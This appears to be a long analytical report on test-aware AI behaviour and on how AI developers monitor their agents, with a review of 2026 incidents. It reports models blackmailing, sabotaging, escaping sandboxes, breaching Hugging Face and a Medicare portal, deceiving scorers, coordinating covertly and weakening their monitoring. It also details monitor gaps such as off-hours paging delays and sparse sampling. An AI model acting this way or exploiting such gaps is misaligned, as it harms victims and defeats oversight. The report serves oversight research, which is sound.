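A correlation between suspicion and good behaviour doesn't show that the suspicion caused the good behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The suspicion might have restrained the model, but whatever made some runs look artificial might also have made blackmail seem less useful.

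Researchers get better evidence by changing the model's suspicion directly. They find the activation pattern that accompanies recognising a test, remove it while the model works and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that doing this in a blackmail scenario cut the rate of written suspicion from 71% to 3% and raised blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. At least some of the original good behaviour apparently depended on the model recognising a test, although removing part of a model's internal activity could also disturb its judgement in other ways. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports the same effect for covert actions, which became more common when researchers removed awareness and less common when they added it.

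Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that their test made models look more dangerous than they were. They tested whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task, and compared the results with similar moments in anonymised sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The explanation seems to be what each model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that it tested respect for warnings did the right thing 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick may ignore it in order to pass. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, and performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the right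 or the wrong purpose shifted it substantially in opposite directions.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in the open model Qwen3-32B. When its reasoning treated a harmful request as a test of instruction-following, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its limits.

These findings fit together if a suspicious model tends to do what it thinks the testers want. Suspicion makes the model look safer in a blackmail scene, where the right answer is fairly obvious, but can make it look worse in a scene with an ambiguous warning. The size of the gap may not carry over to other tests, because Hsu and Arnesen's study matched tests to real sessions only approximately and covered only six models, all from one company.

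### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at rate q in the other runs, the testers will observe a rate of

observed rate = (1 − s) × q

Only runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test can be used to estimate q. With 3,000 clean runs and no suspicion, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on q. If the model suspects a test in 96% of those runs, only 120 count, and the bound rises to 2.5%. This is a pessimistic reading of UK AISI's figure, because many of those suspicions may have been too weak to affect the model's behavior.

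Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the fall in sandbox escapes. By the formula, if Mythos 5.2 were as prone to escape as Mythos 5, suspicion would have to have restrained it in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. That is possible, given the 96% in UK AISI's tests, but two other Claude models suggest another explanation. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores in Anthropic's audits, 35% and 36%, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox six times as often. Something besides suspicion must account for most of that difference, most plausibly better training. The awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

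Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to hide misalignment, including noticing oversight and acting covertly. A clean test result is stronger evidence against a treacherous turn when the model lacks those abilities. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's control over its own chain of thought makes its good results less reassuring than the same results from an older model.

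When a model suspects a test, its bad behaviour is still stronger evidence than its good behaviour, because a model that expects a test and misbehaves anyway has still misbehaved. It might, however, be treating the scene as a game, as Anthropic's models did when they mistook real systems for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the scene is simulated, since models often gave invalid reasons for believing this.

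### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. When the researchers asked models to distinguish records of these simulated sessions from real coding sessions, the models did little better than chance. The study found no confirmed sabotage, and its realism makes that result more informative than the same result on an obvious test.

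The advantage may not last, because when UK AISI repeated the tests with newer models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed their behaviour. Realistic detail may also be the wrong thing to improve, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that suspicion depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scene was. If so, convincing file names in the billing case would matter less than a believable reason for a company to ask an agent to repair that test without giving it the settings.

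Testers can also build tests from real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI took about 1.3 million anonymised conversations, removed the old model's reply from each and had a new model write its own. Graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real rates after release, though the worst errors reached a factor of ten. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, whereas it judged nearly all of the problems in standard benchmarks to be tests.

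Agents are harder to simulate because the new model may issue a command that the old one never tried. OpenAI has another language model invent the command's result, using the recorded session and a copy of the project's files. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in these results can reveal that the setting is artificial. Replayed sessions also contain few strong temptations, and the method can't detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. It estimates everyday misbehaviour well, whereas planted temptations are designed to provoke misbehaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

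The remaining remedy is to accept that models will suspect tests and to detect the suspicion in their internal activity. Testers can then discount the affected runs or repeat them with the suspicion removed. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without such access, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. The readings are imperfect and, like other monitors' scores, could become less reliable if a developer trained on them.

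Keeping test designs out of training data may help as well. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), researchers trained open models on documents that described the typical features of safety tests but included no actual tests. One model's rate of harmful actions in Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios fell from 56.3% to 3.2%. The model also refused more harmless requests, so it may have become more cautious in general. But if part of the drop came from recognising the tests, each published description of a test that tempts models to misbehave makes later ones slightly easier for models to recognise.

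### Do staged scenes create the behaviour they find?

Critics of these tests think many of the positive results are also misleading. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI compared research on AI scheming to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield's team objected that much of the scheming research lacked proper control conditions and described models in terms of human motives. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off, so a model given a threat, a secret and an email account may simply be continuing such a story.

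Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) gives this objection some support. An AI auditor placed Gemini models in 17 simulated coding and research settings without nudging them to misbehave, and the models committed sabotage in 2% to 3% of runs. Most cases came from overeagerness, such as pursuing an assigned target past unstated limits, or from treating the scenario as fiction. When the researchers removed explicit threats or made the limits clear, sabotage fell almost to zero.

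This shows that the scenes affected the models' behavior, as expected in a test based on temptation. How much the results matter depends on how often real work presents the same conditions. Few companies will give an agent proof of an affair shortly before replacing it, but unclear limits and blocked tasks are routine. UK AISI's cheating results are therefore harder to dismiss than the blackmail results, because the cheating required no invented story, only an incentive to take a shortcut.

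The objection is stronger when testers keep varying a task until the model misbehaves. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to do this, and reports that the agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find serious faults, but it can't estimate how common they are, because an auditor that tries thousands of scenarios will probably find even a very rare fault. Testers who report a case should therefore also report the number of tries.

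A good test scenario can also lose its value if developers train on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic trained a model on 10,000 examples of refusing temptations almost identical to those in the test, and its misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the same refusals cut the rate to 3%. Training the model to advise people well on their own dilemmas, which looked nothing like the test, cut it to about 1%. The last result is the most convincing, because the model could not have passed by memorising what a planted temptation looks like.

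## How AI developers monitor their own systems

Tests with planted temptations cover only a small part of what a model will do. A developer also has to monitor ordinary sessions to learn how agents behave on real work and to stop them when something goes wrong. It can most thoroughly monitor agents that are still in training or that work for its own staff, because it controls the computers they run on and can read their reasoning. OpenAI has described its monitoring system in the most detail.

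### OpenAI's first figures

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a monitor that read records of coding agents' work inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor.

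A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. Even if the total was only 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about one session in 20,000. But readers can't tell from the number of alerts how much the monitor missed. If reviewers had confirmed 300 real cases, the report would have been the same whether the monitor had 95% recall and there were about 316 cases in total, or it had 10% recall and there were 3,000.

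OpenAI offered some evidence about recall. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others that nobody had reported. If employees and the monitor found cases independently, the share of employees' cases that the monitor also flagged would estimate its recall. If the monitor missed none of 20 reported cases, its recall would be above about 86% with 95% confidence, rising to above 98% if it missed none of 200.

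Employee reports are unlikely to be an independent check on a monitor, because employees report what they notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, and the monitor will probably detect the same things. An agent that hid its misbehaviour well could escape both, so comparing the two mainly provides evidence that the monitor catches conspicuous misbehaviour.

### New rules for training and testing

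OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after agents in an unmonitored cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The new rules, announced in August, applied to any model that could use tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They covered all reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for reward) and all evaluations of such models.

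According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

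The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue, so an ambiguous alert stops the work. This is the safer default when harm may be irreversible. If most alerts are false, the rule also stops work unnecessarily, which gives OpenAI a strong incentive to improve the monitor's precision. But staff could reduce interruptions just as much by raising the alarm threshold and accepting more misses.

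Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, though the figure varies between workloads. Anthropic's latest classifiers for weapons questions add only about 1%. However, they judge single exchanges, while OpenAI's investigators may have to reconstruct hours of a model's work.

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that went further than the August rules. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, they recommend a live monitor with high recall and a priority alert that reaches an on-call person and automatically pauses the run. They also recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents anyone, including a dishonest agent, from changing them later. The following week, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued that AI systems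 could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other security-critical systems.

### The four layers

On October 29, OpenAI described the enlarged system, which has four automated layers. Each successive layer examines fewer cases and uses more computing power. The table draws on Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

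| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools | Activity that looks like deception, unauthorised action or manipulation of a test |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's whole history and the purpose of its task | Cases that may need a response or further research |
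| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | Network logs, system records and past incidents | Security cases that a person should see |

In the invented billing case, the probe would probably flag step 3, where its score jumped to 0.83. The AI reviewer would read the reasoning about the locked file, and the investigating agent would search the session and find the original refusal. The last layer could check the database's records to confirm that the agent had logged in. This check is valuable because a transcript can mislead. An agent may leave a step out of its account, or write about a break-in that took place only inside a simulation.

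The investigating agent comes in two versions. One looks for security incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. The other looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. A security team might have little interest in a model that lies about a failed test, but the lie could be an early sign of a fault in training. OpenAI's alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns.

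These comparisons address a weakness of monitors that judge one session at a time. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University lists behaviours that current monitors are especially likely to miss, including slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and coordination that is visible only when agents are examined as a group. Reading one agent's full history should help catch the slow attempts, but it might not reveal coordination, because each agent's history could look harmless.

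Arora also says that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. If the billing company has never decided whether agents may use old backups, even a monitor that reads transcripts perfectly can't tell whether the agent broke a rule. Better models won't solve this, because the company has to make that decision.

### Which work skips the probes

The most advanced reinforcement learning runs and all internal use of Codex bypass the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The AI reviewer therefore sees this activity whether or not a probe would have flagged it, which raises recall but costs more to run. The extra expense seems reasonable for models still in training and for agents with access to the company's own code.

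For this work, the AI reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn (when the agent hands control back) and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. A turn may last for hours, so a fixed interval gives the company a known limit on how long an agent can work unchecked.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in October, OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads for models it judged more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it monitored all internal deployments that used tools and most other internal and external deployments.

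These thresholds leave older and weaker models with less coverage. That is sensible if danger rises with capability, but a company can misjudge a new model's capability before it finishes testing.

### What the 5% audit can measure

The probes are designed for high recall, even if that means more false alarms. OpenAI is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.

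The audit catches few extra cases by itself. Let r₀ be the probes' recall and r₁ the AI reviewer's recall on whatever reaches it. The recall of the two layers together is

r₁ × (r₀ + 0.05 × (1 − r₀))

With r₀ = 80% and r₁ = 90%, this is 72.9%, compared with 72% without the audit.

The audit is mainly useful for estimating how many cases the probes miss. It covers one-twentieth of the activity the probes passed, so each case it finds represents about 20. If it finds three in a month, the probes probably passed about 60. Chance has a large effect on such a small count, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175. The estimate is still useful, and each case gives OpenAI an example for improving the probes.

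However, an AI reviewer, not a person, reads the sample, so the audit will never find a kind of misbehaviour that the reviewer doesn't recognise. OpenAI could learn how much this matters by having people read a smaller random sample of what the AI reviewer passes.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors that used GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those that used the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, although the company acknowledges that it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. It gave no detection rates in its October description. Such rates would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the tests. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for an unknown kind, because that requires counting the cases the monitor missed.

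OpenAI has another way to look for unfamiliar failures in everyday use. A model reads conversations for signs that the user was unhappy or that the reply didn't help, then tries to work out what went wrong, so nobody needs to predict the fault in advance. OpenAI reports that this can reveal misaligned behaviour even when users haven't consciously noticed it. But the method depends on the user reacting to something, so it is poorly suited to catching an agent that does the requested work well and causes harm somewhere the user never looks.

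### From alarm to shutdown

OpenAI ranks alerts by severity. Only alerts at the highest level, P0, immediately page its security team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). When paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

False alarms limit when alerts can page people. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work page people only during business hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. If business hours end at 6 p.m. on Friday and resume at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert could wait 63 hours. The August target of 30 minutes is therefore a poor guide to response times across all kinds of work.

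Paging people around the clock for every alert could cause the alarm fatigue that hospitals have measured. Limiting pages to the areas OpenAI thinks are most dangerous preserves people's attention for them, but it delays the response to other alerts, and a sufficiently capable agent might learn when that delay is longest.

An automatic pause would remove much of the delay. Some critical alerts can already pause the activity they concern. In late October, OpenAI was still developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, so the August rule depended partly on staff being available to apply it.

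Stopping an agent is also harder than it sounds, because research jobs run in many places and their code changes often. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, the central system that OpenAI introduced in November for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model.
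3. That software asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the number as terminated and refuses all later requests.

The longest delay between the decision and the last output is 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself fails, every request for output fails too, which engineers call "fail-closed". An agent therefore can't escape control by disabling the service, but an ordinary fault could interrupt a lot of research.

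OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because that software has fewer and more uniform parts than the research jobs. An agent that rewrote its own job would still need permission to produce more text, but refusing it might not stop an ordinary program that the agent had started on another machine.

If a check comes 30 minutes after a misdeed, the page takes 15 minutes, and staff use their full 30 minutes to judge the alert, the agent stops about 75 minutes after the misdeed, not counting the time the automated layers need. The switch's 35 seconds add little to that total. OpenAI would save much more time with more frequent checks and automatic pauses than with a faster switch.

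Every research job that runs agents through Control Room must also have an approved safety case. After agents weakened the monitoring on jobs they had launched, OpenAI said it would require a separate monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically end any workload that did not meet this requirement. This should help with coverage failures, where a good monitor exists but nobody has connected it, but a safety case can't establish that the monitor detects every kind of misbehaviour.

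### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

When a monitor flags a session during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the session in the training data. This is meant to avoid teaching the model to hide its misbehaviour, as happened when Baker and colleagues trained a model against its monitor. The monitor runs in parallel, so training doesn't wait for its results.

Under this policy, if an agent earns a high reward by cheating, training will reinforce the cheating even if the monitor detects it. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend removing opportunities to cheat from the training tasks and having graders penalise attempts, while keeping the chain of thought hidden from the graders. A model can still learn to hide its actions from such a grader, but the penalties do not depend directly on the reasoning that the monitor reads.

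OpenAI does consider the flags when deciding whether to continue or modify a training run, according to *How we measure alignment*. It also tracks how they change during the run and investigates what might be causing them. This creates some of the selection pressure that threatens the "bumpers" plan. But the pressure is probably much weaker than with direct training, because a few staff decisions give a model far less to adapt to than a score on every session.

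The trend in flags is also easier to interpret than the total number. If the monitor and the tasks stay the same, a sudden rise suggests the model has changed. A fall is ambiguous, but OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before release, which should help explain it.

### Monitoring customers' agents

OpenAI also monitors outside customers' use of tools with models that exceed its critical threshold for cyberattack ability. The customer version of the monitoring system can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Unlike the internal system, it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

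A customer's agent may receive weaker monitoring than the same model would inside OpenAI, partly for privacy reasons. Some customers have agreements that prevent OpenAI from keeping their data, so the monitor may have less context. The monitor also covers only one of the two main interfaces that software developers use to reach the models.

On the other hand, the customer may be a better judge of what the agent was allowed to do. The billing company, unlike OpenAI, would know whether a colleague had left the backup for agents to use. An alert sent to the customer reaches someone who knows this, if the customer has staff who read it.

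### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares what the three companies had published by the end of October. Anthropic's account comes from its August 2026 risk report, which describes the situation in mid-July. An automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the work is done. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic reports that it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

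The models that monitor internal use are weaker than the models they monitor, as in trusted monitoring. OpenAI's comparison of monitors suggests that using a weaker monitor can reduce recall, although the size of the difference is uncertain because the prompt was tuned for one model.

Anthropic states that its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but it publishes no percentages. For some traffic, it reviews only a 0.2% sample. At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave in about 1,500 sessions for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 60 sessions for a 5% sample. A 0.2% sample can help estimate how often common faults occur, but it is very unlikely to catch a rare one.

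METR has twice examined these arrangements. In March 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found gaps in coverage, one of which Anthropic fixed within a day. Very basic attempts at manipulation also fooled the monitors. In October, METR reviewed the August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. It also found human review lagged by days. If METR is right, Anthropic will need better monitoring as its models become more capable, even if their behaviour stays the same.

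METR also reported an incident involving Mythos 5 in which a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The monitor had apparently accepted the model's explanations for its actions. An agent that believes a false justification could mislead a monitor in this way without trying to. The result comes from one incident, so it doesn't overturn the experiments in which reasoning helped, but it does suggest that a developer should run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when they disagree.

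In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan that treats AI agents as possible insider threats, as its 2025 safety plan did. The new plan adapts MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, and proposes measuring a monitoring system by its coverage, ability to detect, and response time.

These measures fit together in a simple way. If misbehaviour is equally likely in monitored and unmonitored work, and if speed of response doesn't depend on the kind of case, then

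share of harm prevented = coverage × recall × share of caught cases stopped in time

A system with 90% coverage, 80% recall and timely responses to 60% of the cases it catches would prevent about 43% of the harm. None of these figures looks disastrous alone, so a company that publishes only its best one can mislead readers. The result could be worse in practice, because an agent trying to avoid detection would favor unmonitored work.

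Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to check about a million coding-agent tasks after they happened. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness and showed no hostile intent. Most cases in the company's simulated sabotage tests had similar causes. The prototype became the basis for a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark. A security executive at the company said parts of the wider plan were already in use, but Google DeepMind hasn't specified which. Diario TI found no published outside review of the company's monitoring.

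Less is public about Meta's monitoring. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents that the companies used internally. Meta gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This is evidence that Meta accepts some outside scrutiny, but not that it has a monitoring system comparable to those the other three have described.

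### Outside checks

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. They could see the company's code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to Diario TI, they also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI intended to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

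An outsider can find problems that a company's own statistics don't reveal, such as the gap in Codex traffic. Sessions that never reach a monitor produce no flags and no recorded misses, so they don't change the monitor's measured recall. To find them, someone has to compare the list of sessions that ran with the list of sessions that the monitor read.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, and they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs. METR's summary at first reported OpenAI's statement that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR corrected this a week later because one repair was still in progress. The review covered the system as of July 21, so it doesn't show whether the four layers that OpenAI described in October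 work.

Signatories of the EU's code of practice must give regulators five random samples from each evaluation. These samples can help regulators understand what the evaluation involved and notice if a test was badly designed, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaved in 1% of an evaluation's runs, five random samples would have only about a 5% chance of including one of those runs.

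The samples give only indirect evidence of monitorability, because they don't have to include the model's reasoning. A regulator could judge monitorability only if companies submitted chains of thought or the results of monitorability tests. Companies might resist publishing complete chains of thought, since competitors could train models on them, but they could give a regulator confidential access.

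UK AISI set out plans for voluntary standards on monitoring in a letter of November 30, 2026. Google DeepMind's measures would be an obvious starting point, because a company can measure coverage and response time and an outsider can verify them. Recall will be much harder to standardise, because a company that chooses its own test cases can report a high figure without having a good monitor. A useful standard would therefore need planted cases that the company hasn't seen, a fixed false positive rate, and separate results for each kind of misbehaviour. The evaluators would have to keep replacing the cases, since developers will train their monitors on any that become public.

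## What the incidents of 2026 showed about monitoring

In most of the serious incidents of 2026, no misalignment monitor appears to have been running. The developers learned what their agents had done from a network alert, a victim or old records. The table shows how long that took.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model attacks outside systems during a test | January | August | About seven months |
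| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Nine days from the start |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | September | September | About 18 minutes |

### Checks on single actions

A long-running model used inside OpenAI spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted its results publicly. OpenAI had restricted the model to a limited group and was monitoring its use, but many of the company's safety controls evaluated one action at a time and so missed a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

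OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures, which its existing tests had not caught. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added the monitor that reads a whole session. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on July 20, and saw no serious circumvention in that time.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity, but did not report a detection rate. The model also didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour, which makes the comparison less exact.

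One of the commands the monitor missed would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this miss by its outcome, the rating makes the monitor look better than it was, because the monitor did not cause the time-out.

The public post also shows why late detection can be inadequate even when nobody is hurt. A company can't take back information that others have already read, whether it is a benchmark method, a password or a weapon design. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several other benchmark participants had already read it and used the method in their own record attempts.

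### The warnings before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach grew out of a test of hacking ability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat the program that scored the test.

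OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding. Ordinary security tools on its network did give it warnings.

On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders correctly traced it to a hacking test whose agents were passing messages to each other, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert on July 5 led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. Responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They let hacking tests resume on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day.

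Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. A third alert, on July 19, concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until it investigated this alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. Before the technical report came out, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that OpenAI simply didn't look. That is fair for the agents' reasoning, which no monitor was reading. But OpenAI's security staff did look twice, and the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered.

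The staff had a difficult judgement to make, because attacking a computer system is obvious misbehaviour in most settings but is the agent's job in a hacking test. Responders therefore learn little from an alarm about hacking unless they also know which systems the agent is allowed to attack. All three alerts also came at a weekend, which is a reason to worry about OpenAI's later practice of paging people only during business hours for most kinds of work.

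A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had much clearer evidence. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. It also reviewed its training records and found that models had cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which reinforced it.

OpenAI could have used the tasks to decide where to look. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A developer with limited money for monitoring could start with the sessions in which an agent can't succeed honestly.

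OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the research model that had led the attack and extended its monitoring to training and evaluations. It also said it was adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. These are decoys, like the false password in the invented billing case.

### Breaches found in old records

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident uncovered an earlier breach. On June 18, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files. According to OpenAI, these included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and there was no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

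Nobody noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI's monitoring still focused on coding, so it probably did not cover this test. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the 30 days between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", and that it sent its notice to a public mailbox. A perfect monitor could have removed the 54 days before discovery, but the other 30 depended on how quickly people at OpenAI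 decided to tell the victim.

Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That was fortunate, because nobody could limit the damage for almost two months.

Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitor should have treated a refusal followed by a second attempt as a red flag. In the billing case, this rule would fire at step 2, when the agent searches other folders for the settings, giving more warning than the tripwire at step 3. But it would produce many more false alarms, because agents often meet refusals in ordinary work and usually respond by trying something harmless. The rule therefore looks better suited to choosing which sessions a second monitor should check than to stopping sessions.

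Researchers outside OpenAI uncovered another case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

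Anthropic also found its incidents by searching old records, in this case 141,006 past test runs. It reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. They ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

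The first search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

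The four incidents comprised seven test runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. At that rate, even a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would raise about 480 false alarms alongside the seven real cases. But the original search missed the fourth incident simply because it never covered the relevant transcripts.

UK AISI reported a separate incident on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there.

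### Which monitors would have caught Claude

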